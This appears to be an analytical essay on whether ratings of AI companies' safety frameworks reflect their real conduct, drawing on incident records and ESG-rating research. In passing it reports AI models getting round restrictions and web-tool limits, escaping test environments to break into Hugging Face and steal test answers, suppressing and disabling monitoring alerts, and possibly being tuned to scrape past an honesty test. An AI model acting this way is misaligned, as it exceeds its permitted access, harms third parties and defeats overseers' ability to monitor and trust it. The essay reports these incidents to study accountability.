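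Companies could gain the most in governance, where the ceiling is 75 percent and the median is 20. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is 28 percent and the median is 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, while good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. A company looking for easy points would therefore start by writing about committees, audits and reporting lines.

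Some of this wording would be risky to copy, though. Anthropic earns 75 percent on one criterion for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board of directors. If another company falsely claimed to have a similar trust, a reporter could easily expose the lie. NVIDIA's promise of "regular safety drills" would be safer to copy, because outsiders can't easily check whether the drills take place. The 51 percent is therefore an upper limit on what a company could gain by copying its peers' wording, and a cautious company would gain less.

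On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Perhaps the leaders have something to learn from the others. Stelling and colleagues also raise the possibility that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out their commitments and so find ambitious ones easier to publish. A promise to stop if a model becomes dangerous is easy to make if you don't expect to build such a model. G42, which has the top marks for external audit and for a management risk committee, may be a separate case. SaferAI contributed to its framework, so G42 may have had a better idea of what the scorers wanted.

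Rewriting a framework raises a company's score less when the rating uses more varied evidence. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort", and its first recommendation to each of the four companies without a framework is to publish one. But frameworks are only one of the six domains in its index. Mistral scored 0.33 on a scale where a D- is worth 0.7. If it published a framework good enough to raise its grade in that domain from an F to a C, its overall score would rise by about a third of a point, and it would still fail.

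### Where the argument weakens

The argument is weaker if writing a commitment makes staff more likely to carry it out. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this. When an employer can measure the first of two tasks but not the second, the best bonus for the first is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on the first and second tasks. C₂₂ is how fast the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one task gets as the worker does more of the other. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, and can even fall below zero. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus grows.

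For AI safety, the first task is writing the text and the second is following it in practice, which is surely worth far more. Suppose practice is worth ten times as much, so that B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 10. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.2, the expression equals −1, and a rater should ignore the text or even penalise it. If the ratio is −0.2, the expression equals 3, and the rater should reward text three times as strongly as its own value justifies. Because practice matters so much more, even a slight tendency for writing to help or hinder it can determine whether grading text is a good idea.

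Writing a framework could plausibly improve practice. An engineer who thinks a test was rushed can object more effectively if a published policy requires the test. The version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored commits the company to letting staff report breaches anonymously to a named officer, which would be hard to do without a written policy. Stelling and colleagues think that current frameworks are better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold them to account. If so, drafting a framework may improve practice even when the published version is vague. But a company can also write its framework to suit raters and regulators while giving its engineers different instructions, in which case the framework doesn't improve practice.

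Another possibility is that companies care too little about grades to respond to them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time, which is some evidence that they do care. But four companies skipped the summer 2026 survey, even though answering is itself one of the indicators and must be among the easiest ways to improve a grade. Those four seem unlikely to rewrite a whole framework for the sake of a grade.

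The two companies that revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study also made changes that count against the argument. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it wrote only that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also removed a figure from one of its thresholds, which had given a doubling of the recent pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. Both companies lost marks on several criteria. A company trying to please SaferAI would have done the opposite, although neither could have known exactly how many marks it would lose.

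Companies may be removing firm wording from their promises because they are indifferent to grades, or because they expect someone, such as an employee, a journalist or a regulator, to hold them to it. Either explanation would weaken the argument. If a company could ignore its promises without consequences, it would have little reason to water them down. SaferAI gives its best marks to firm, specific commitments, but breaches of these are usually the easiest to catch. A company that has to choose between a better score and a safer legal position may well prefer vague wording. Some revisions may also be honest corrections of promises that turned out to make no sense, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge.

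Dropping a promise can have very little effect on a company's broader ratings. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an overall C+ before and after the company dropped its commitment to pause.

### Careful companies that publish little

Ratings based on text can also err in the opposite direction and give too low a score to a company that does more than it writes. In the worked example, suppose one company scores 80 for text and 20 for practice, and another scores 20 for text and 80 for practice. At one unit of effort per point of text and five per point of practice, the first company has put in 180 units and the second 420. If text counts for 80 percent of the rating, the first company gets 68 and the second gets 32, even though the second scored four times as high on practice and put in more than twice the effort.

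Stelling and colleagues accept that this can happen but think the penalty is partly deserved, because they chose criteria covering practices that companies ought to document publicly. They recognise that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but see this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. That is a fair answer when a company is merely reluctant to be held to anything. It is less convincing when a company has good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting its security arrangements, or when its strengths are hard to put into a policy. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it may undervalue a company's safety culture because it concentrates on practices it can observe and document.

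Companies also adjust what they say to suit their audience. In *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan News article about firms that understate their environmental progress, researcher Tom Lyon says companies communicate "based on who's watching them most closely". An AI developer that worries more about lawyers or competitors than about raters might have a thin framework for reasons unrelated to how careful it is.

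A careful company can document good practice more easily than a careless one can fake it, because it only has to describe tests it already runs and need not fear exposure. But this advantage is only as large as the chance that someone will catch the careless company. If that chance is close to zero, both companies can publish the same paragraph equally easily, and a scorer who reads only that paragraph will give them the same mark.

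## Do companies with better-rated frameworks behave better?

A company benefits from an empty promise only until people find out, so what they have found so far matters. The public record is short, consisting of documents that companies published late or not at all, failures they disclosed themselves, a complaint from a senior employee who quit, and allegations by watchdogs and reporters. Few of these cases show a company plainly breaking its own framework. Most depend on disputed wording, and some embarrassed a company but did not involve anything its framework promised.

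### Missing and late documents

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. A few months earlier, Google had released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and taken several weeks to publish a model card for it. Outsiders noticed both gaps quickly, since all they had to do was look for the document.

Both lapses were embarrassing, but neither clearly breached a safety framework. When Grok 4 came out, xAI had published only a draft framework, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes as largely placeholders. xAI published the fuller version in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had agreed to at Seoul. Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on major new models, but that promise had no deadline, and Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental.

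A later case at Google does concern its framework, which commits the company to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, infers that the updated Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and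 that the public had used that model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluation.

If Google ran the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise, because the commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, is to evaluate, not to publish by a set date. Anyone could confirm that the document was missing, but only Google knows what testing it did and when, so the case is disputed.

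Skipped internal work is much harder for outsiders to detect than a missing document. To notice a missing model card, they need to know only that the model is out and that the company promised a card. To catch a skipped test, they must know that the test was due, which may depend on results the company hasn't published, and find out that nobody ran it. Most known lapses would therefore involve publication even if companies skipped internal procedures far more often than they failed to publish documents.

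### Failures that companies disclosed

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule. If a model lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty under pressure, xAI would not deploy it. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

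xAI broke its framework unless the framework exempted coding models. This is the closest thing to a clear breach in the public record, and outsiders could see it because xAI had committed to a specific number. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. The score alone doesn't show whether xAI made the model more honest or just worked on the test until the model passed.

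Anthropic has disclosed more about its own failures than most companies, though the failures are of a different sort. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal impact.

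The October report was embarrassing for Anthropic, but it is not evidence that the company broke its framework. Anthropic described what a model did, and a model can misbehave even when staff follow every procedure in the policy. A reader could reasonably take the incidents as a sign that the safeguards were inadequate, but the incidents alone don't show whether anyone neglected a promised safeguard.

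An earlier disclosure shows how hard such events are to find, even for people with full access. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave it a real connection. Anthropic had found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across only in August, while gathering material for METR, and that set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

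Anthropic took seven months to find one of these incidents, even though it was looking for them and had a written record of everything the model did. If a company never runs a test, it has no transcript to search. An honest company might not know that it had failed to follow its framework, and a rater who relied on the company's own account would not know either.

### A departing insider

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for twelve of its launches, so he is well placed to compare what the company publishes with how it works. He resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves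 too little room for care. He wants the same rigour as at a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, and repeated the charge in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. A scorer with a checklist can find a missing rule, but if Robinson is right, OpenAI could add every clause that SaferAI recommends without fixing the main problem.

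His departure still falls in the embarrassing category, because a general complaint about haste doesn't identify a commitment that OpenAI broke. One former employee's view of a large company also may not be typical, since people who are content with how a company handles safety seldom resign and write essays about it.

OpenAI's handling of its risk team is similarly difficult to score. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company gave the team's work to senior staff in other groups, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, so no single team now oversees all the risks. The split came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. But OpenAI also slowed work on Astra when it found that the model might have reached the Critical threshold, which is the kind of response its framework was meant to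 produce. People could cite these events to argue either that OpenAI takes its framework seriously or that it doesn't.

### Watchdogs, reporters and OpenAI's framework

The most detailed argument about whether a company broke its framework began with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI called this the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was activating the associated safeguards anyway.

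The Midas Project objected that OpenAI had left out some of the required safeguards. It argued that under the framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

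OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. On its reading, the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber ability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal experts agreed. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

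The two sides agree on much of what happened. OpenAI treated the model as High and released it without the full set of misalignment safeguards because it thought they were not required. They disagree about what the framework means. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found it unambiguous, and Gallagher reports that two outside analysts, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, reached the same conclusion. Even under OpenAI's reading, the company could not be certain that the safeguards were unnecessary, because by its own admission it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for working autonomously.

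No authority has publicly settled the matter. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. The allegation is best recorded as disputed, though the critics' reading of the text is the more natural one if Calvin, Adler and Mowshowitz are right about it.

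OpenAI's defence became harder to reuse five months later, in July 2026, when two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026), Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model had plainly shown long-range autonomy.

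According to the same article, several experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought so on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that OpenAI could argue otherwise. The threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review.

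OpenAI's technical report later showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI had also switched off its usual deployment safeguards for the test, but Anthropic does the same in its own cybersecurity tests and calls it standard practice, because the purpose is to find out what a model can do without them.

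The missing monitoring looks bad for OpenAI, whose framework calls for protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. It would be a breach if the test counted as such use, but the framework leaves room to argue that it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it is rewriting the framework, so the question of a breach may never be settled.

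*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a more basic criticism. OpenAI promises to halt at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it also decides what that standard is. The post calls this circular, because OpenAI could follow the process perfectly and outsiders would still learn nothing about safety. A company can fully keep a promise like this with almost any level of caution.

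In September, the Midas Project made a complaint that was easier to check. OpenAI had published a second policy in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. It requires the company to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and added that it assesses models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

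The three system cards don't include the tiers. OpenAI might have assigned them privately, in which case the argument would be about whether it also had to publish them. This allegation is still disputed, but the facts behind it are much firmer than those in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check the cards and see that the tiers are missing.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on other grounds on 16 November, alleging that its safety promises were deceptive and its conduct was a public nuisance. Boone mentions no claim under SB 53. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. No court has tested Bonta's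 claims.

Part of Bonta's case comes from OpenAI's own reports. The complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that had found the same problem and not disclosed it would have given the attorney general less evidence.

For the same reason, counting known lapses is a poor way to rank companies. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often in the record partly because they publish a lot and reporters watch them closely. DeepSeek and Mistral have no framework, so they cannot break one. Comparing framework scores with conduct requires a measure of conduct that covers all the companies, and the closest available is the Current Harms domain of the AI Safety Index.

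### Framework grades against harm grades

The table shows the two grades side by side, from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition. Companies with the same grade each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Rank | Current Harms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 1 | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | C | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 3 | C | 2.5 |
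| Meta | C- | 4 | D- | 6.5 |
| xAI | D | 5 | F | 8.5 |
| Z.ai (no framework) | D- | 6.5 | C- | 4.5 |
| Alibaba (no framework) | D- | 6.5 | C- | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek (no framework) | F | 8.5 | D- | 6.5 |
| Mistral (no framework) | F | 8.5 | F | 8.5 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.74 for all nine companies, on a scale where 1 means the orderings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Most of that agreement comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which take the first three places in both columns. Among the other six companies, the correlation is 0.06. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, both do better on harms than Meta and xAI, which each have one.

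The correlation of 0.06 is weak evidence because it is based on only six companies, and excluding one can change it completely. It rises to 0.47 without xAI and falls to −0.38 if Mistral is excluded instead. The figure is consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction.

The result is quite different when the companies without frameworks are left out. Among the five that have one, the rankings on frameworks and harms match as closely as the tie between OpenAI and Google DeepMind allows, with a correlation of 0.97. If the framework grades had been assigned to these five companies at random, a match that close would occur about once in sixty tries. The nine-company comparison therefore combines two findings. Companies with better-graded frameworks do better on harms, as far as five cases can show, but having a framework does not guarantee a better record than having none.

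Some of this agreement may arise because the same reviewers graded both frameworks and harms. Someone who has just read Anthropic's detailed framework may judge its incidents more kindly. SaferAI's scores provide a partial check because its staff did not grade the harms. The correlation between its scores for the same five companies' frameworks and the institute's harm grades is 0.82. It is lower because SaferAI put Meta just above Google DeepMind. The institute's reviewers' overall impressions of the companies therefore probably don't explain all of the agreement, although SaferAI's scorers also knew which companies had a reputation for safety.

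The index's grades for Risk Assessment follow the framework grades more closely than the harm grades do. The correlation between Safety Frameworks and Risk Assessment is 0.95 across all nine companies and 0.87 among the lower six. Reviewers in both domains rely mainly on companies' own accounts. They rely on them less in Current Harms, where the correlation with framework grades nearly disappears among the lower six. This pattern would appear if framework grades partly measured how well a company documents its work. It would also appear if companies with good frameworks really did test more, but their testing had little to do with the harms graded in Current Harms.

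That second explanation deserves weight because the harms domain covers such different things. One of the index's reviewers called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and mentioned a jury finding of $375 million against the company. xAI failed largely because of the sexual images that people had made with Grok. Safety frameworks deal with other dangers, so Meta could follow its own fully and still get a D-. Alibaba's C- came in large part from benchmark results that one reviewer thought stronger than expected. Reviewers noted that an Alibaba agent had acted without permission, but credited the company with handling the incident properly.

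Differences in exposure may also affect companies' public records. Meta's products reach an enormous number of people, including many teenagers, and American courts and newspapers expose much of what goes wrong. A smaller developer, or one operating where problems are less likely to become public, could have a cleaner record without being more careful.

Even a strong correlation would not show that good frameworks cause good conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have large safety teams and plenty of money, which help with writing policies, doing well on safety benchmarks and answering surveys. A person could often guess correctly from framework grades which companies take safety more seriously overall, even if the frameworks changed nothing.

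### Has any company rewritten its framework to raise its score?

No well-documented case has come to light of a company adding a clause to its framework because a rater wanted it, with no intention of acting on it. Proving one would take evidence of both the motive and the lack of intent. A draft might show the motive, but companies don't publish their drafts.

Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. When the Future of Life Institute released its Winter 2025 index, Cumming wrote that it included recommendations for each company on improving its safety practices "and their resulting scores". The institute presumably hopes that companies will improve their practices to raise their scores.

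Meta may have updated its framework in April 2026 in response to its rating. Its grade in that domain rose from D+ in the winter edition to C- in the summer, and reviewers praised the new version's threat modelling. Google DeepMind also updated its framework that month, adding material on manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, but its grade fell from C+ to C. The reviewers objected to its retreat on pausing, among other things. If Google DeepMind was also trying to improve its rating, it failed.

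Meta's rise has other possible explanations. A one-step change is small when a handful of people assign the grades, and the panel had gained a new member, Robert Trager, since the winter. The reviewers also found that Meta had run more internal and external evaluations, so its practice may have improved along with its framework. The institute connects the spring's fuller frameworks with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so companies would probably have rewritten their policies in those months even if nobody had been grading them.

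G42's rating gives more reason to suspect bias, because SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework, which it then ranked third of twelve. A rater that helped draft a document may well find its wording clear and its priorities sensible.

This still does not prove that G42 was gaming the rating. A company that sincerely wanted better risk management could have gone to SaferAI for help, and the resulting document would match SaferAI's idea of good risk management. Even with that help, G42 scored only 24 percent, nine points behind OpenAI and less than half of what a company could get by copying the best wording from each of its peers. Someone would have to look at what G42 does with the framework to find out whether it is more than good drafting. The index can't be used to check this because G42 is not among the nine companies it covers. SaferAI was right to disclose its role,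 but it would do better to have someone else score a framework it helped with.

Raters have also given companies credit for signing relevant safety commitments, which takes less work than writing a framework. The institute says that signing them raised the Safety Frameworks scores of the four companies that had no framework to grade. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

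Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments but, as of July 2026, had not published the frameworks they promised there. Any credit they receive for signing therefore rewards a promise they have not kept, which the public can verify without inside access. Any such credit is small, since Mistral still failed the domain and Z.ai got only a D-.

The information-sharing domain has more indicators of this kind. Companies can earn credit for signing the European Union's code of practice and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Cumming reports that Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement. The institute lists the statement among its own projects, so it is grading companies partly on whether they support its campaign. A signature can still be informative, because it may hurt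 a company's standing with investors or commit it to real legal duties, as the European code does. It is weaker evidence when signing has no such consequences and the signatory carries on as before.

The frameworks that companies have plainly written for a particular audience were written for lawmakers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy that raters usually grade. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, and concludes that Anthropic was minimising what the law could hold it to. However, a company that faces a fine for every missed promise may write a more ambitious voluntary policy if that policy is separate from its legal one. OpenAI followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework, in addition to its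 older Preparedness Framework.

Raters now have to choose which document to grade. If they grade Anthropic's voluntary policy, they reward detailed commitments that, according to Gallagher, the law does not require Anthropic to keep. Anthropic would probably score lower on the compliance document, even though its staff would be working the same way as before.

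## What happened in other fields where raters relied on documents?

Companies have published AI safety frameworks only since 2023, and a dozen companies are too few to show whether good documents go with good conduct. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings have covered thousands of companies for much longer. They score a company on matters such as pollution, the treatment of workers and the independence of its board. Commercial raters sell these scores to investors and base them heavily on what companies publish about themselves.

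### Do high ESG scores go with good conduct?

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, checked ESG claims against records that companies do not write themselves. They compared 147 American mutual funds that described themselves as ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with 2,428 other funds that the same institutions ran in the same years. This kept differences between careful and careless institutions from distorting the result. They also adjusted for how much each fund had invested in technology, fossil fuels and "sin" stocks such as tobacco.

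To measure conduct, they used Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from more than 50 federal agencies. For each fund and year, they calculated the percentage of the fund's money in companies that had broken a given type of law. If a fund had $10 in companies with a labour violation and $30 in companies without one, its figure was 25 percent. They made similar calculations for carbon emissions.

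| Companies held | ESG funds compared with other funds of the same institution |
|---|---|
| Share with a labour violation | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Share with an environmental violation | No clear difference |
| Environmental penalties | Higher |
| Share with a consumer protection violation | 2.3 points lower |
| Share disclosing their direct carbon emissions | 9.3 points higher |
| Direct carbon emissions | No clear difference |
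| Emissions from suppliers, transport and other indirect sources | Higher, in total and per dollar of revenue |
| ESG scores | Higher |

The gap in labour violations is modest. The average fund had 37 percent of its money in companies with a violation that year, so ESG funds had about a tenth more. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also describe the ESG funds' environmental record as worse, but their detailed results show larger penalties, not more frequent violations. ESG funds did better on consumer protection, possibly because those cases tend to get more press coverage. Still, customers paid higher fees for ESG funds, whose companies behaved no better on most measures.

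The fund managers did hold companies with higher ESG scores, but those scores were a poor guide to conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal followed two widely used scores, KLD and Asset4, for the same companies over several years. A company's scores rose when it disclosed more and when it published its direct emissions, however high those emissions were. They did not fall when it paid larger federal penalties. This method cannot detect lasting differences between companies, so the scores might still have separated habitual offenders from the rest. But scores that do not change with a company's behaviour cannot reward it for improving.

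MSCI, which owns KLD, says one goal of its ratings is to measure a company's resilience to ESG risks. ESG raters could therefore reply that a typical labour violation has little bearing on what they measure, because the median penalty was under $20,000, which is trivial to a large company and its investors. However, 22 of the 25 largest ESG funds told customers they chose or avoided companies on ESG grounds, without giving financial consequences as the reason.

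Lopez-de-Silanes, McCahery and Pudschedl (2019), in *ESG Performance and Disclosure*, compared countries with different disclosure rules and also found that scores rose with the amount a company disclosed. They concluded that companies with good scores are mostly just disclosing more. The correlation could arise because well-run companies have more good news to publish, but the violation records make that explanation less convincing.

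*Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found that the companies with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic chemicals and comply less with environmental law. Some may have been covering up a bad record, but a company whose business pollutes heavily also has more need of an environmental management system. Similarly, an AI company close to building a dangerous model has more reason to write a detailed framework than one that is years away.

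Sustainability reports also became vaguer as more companies published them. In *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*, Kim describes a project that used large language models to analyse more than 15,000 documents from over 2,100 American companies, covering 1998 to 2023. After 2015, companies published many more reports and signed up to more voluntary reporting standards. Meanwhile, the average report became less specific, gave fewer figures and contained more promotional language, which the researchers call "fluff". Newcomers with thin reports account for part of the change, but companies that had been reporting for years also became less specific and gave fewer figures.

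Kim's explanation is that anyone can see whether a company has published a report or adopted a named standard, so a company that does neither looks bad. People agree much less on what a good report should contain, so it is harder to shame a company for a vague one. AI companies may be doing the same. In 2025, the number of published frameworks more than doubled, and xAI and Google DeepMind replaced some of their firm wording with looser language. SaferAI's scoring should discourage this because it marks down vague commitments. ESG scores that rise with the amount a company discloses are worse in this respect.

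These studies show that scores and reports can be poor guides to conduct. None shows that ratings made companies behave worse, which is the stronger of the two claims that economists' multitask model allows. To learn whether ratings change conduct, researchers have to follow companies after they are rated.

### Poorly rated companies that cleaned up

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, did this for several hundred companies. They used environmental ratings from KLD, one of the two raters whose scores later did not track violations. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many companies received their first rating for reasons unrelated to any change in their behaviour. The study's outcome measure was the quantity of toxic chemicals each company released, according to the figures that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency.

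Companies that received a poor first rating then cut their emissions more than other companies did. Most of this improvement came from companies in heavily regulated industries and companies that still had cheap ways to improve. A later study by Sharkey and Bromley followed companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and others that remained unrated. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, the study found that being rated had an effect whatever rating a company received.

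This is the best evidence against a cynical view of ratings, because the companies released less pollution rather than only writing about it. Its relevance to grading documents depends on what KLD was scoring. KLD gave companies separate marks for environmental "strengths" and "concerns". Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the concerns summarised a company's past pollution fairly well, and that companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more regulations. The strengths did not accurately predict later pollution or violations.

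A company with a poor KLD rating had a reason to pollute less, and researchers could use government figures to check whether it did. But an AI company with a poor framework score can raise it by rewriting the framework. Chatterji and Toffel's result strongly supports rating companies partly on what they do, but it is weaker support for rating them on their policies alone.

Good ratings can also backfire. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes research finding that companies gave less after a rater identified them as generous. The researchers suspect that managers did not want to look careless with shareholders' money or attract more scrutiny. Financial analysts and large investors did penalise companies with favourable ratings, although they took longer to react. An AI company might feel similar pressure if its investors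 took a high safety grade to mean slow products, but there is no evidence yet that this has happened.

### Decoupling and gaming

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a formal policy that does not govern its daily practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this gap policy–practice decoupling. They argue that it has distracted researchers from a more common and more serious problem, means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does little to advance the organisation's goals. In the terms used for AI frameworks, policy–practice decoupling is a failure of adherence, and means–ends decoupling is a failure of adequacy.

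Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling where organisations are under pressure to show that they follow their policies but nobody can easily tell whether the policies work. Such organisations put more and more effort into monitoring and evaluation. Their internal structures become more complicated, they reform themselves constantly, and they often divert resources from their main goals. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) draws a related distinction, in American nonprofits, between adopting a practice only for show and implementing it only for show.

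An AI company that tried to satisfy every rater could easily end up in this position. It might have a risk committee, an internal auditor and quarterly reports, all working as its framework describes, and still have no test that reliably detects a dangerous model. A rater who checked only whether staff followed the procedures would miss this. OpenAI and Anthropic now each maintain two frameworks, and Anthropic published five versions of one of its frameworks in 2026. That could be the constant reform that Bromley and Powell describe, or a reasonable response to new laws and fast-moving technology.

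Companies can also fail to follow their policies without intending to. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies facing identical pressures let their practices diverge from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordinating across the company, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes an unintended result of their separate decisions. An AI company whose policy staff and engineers rarely talk to each other could break its framework unintentionally. The public would be no safer than if the company had lied, but the remedy would be better management rather than punishment for deceit.

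Gaming is more deliberate. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the U.S. News & World Report rankings. They define gaming as manipulating rules and numbers in ways that don't serve their purpose, or even undermine it. The rankings counted the admission test scores of full-time students, so some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes. The rankings also counted how many graduates had jobs, so some schools temporarily hired their own graduates.

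These schools gamed numbers rather than policy documents, which they could do because they supplied the figures themselves and the definitions were loose enough to allow it. A rater who relied on statistics from the companies, instead of reading their frameworks as SaferAI does, would have the same problem. The xAI model that scored just inside the company's own limit for dishonesty is an example.

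The rankings also led law schools to put more scholarship money into attracting applicants with high test scores, which left less for those who needed help. Schools found the rankings very hard to ignore because applicants used them to choose where to go. AI companies are under less pressure, as shown by the four that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's latest survey.

### A rating based on inspection

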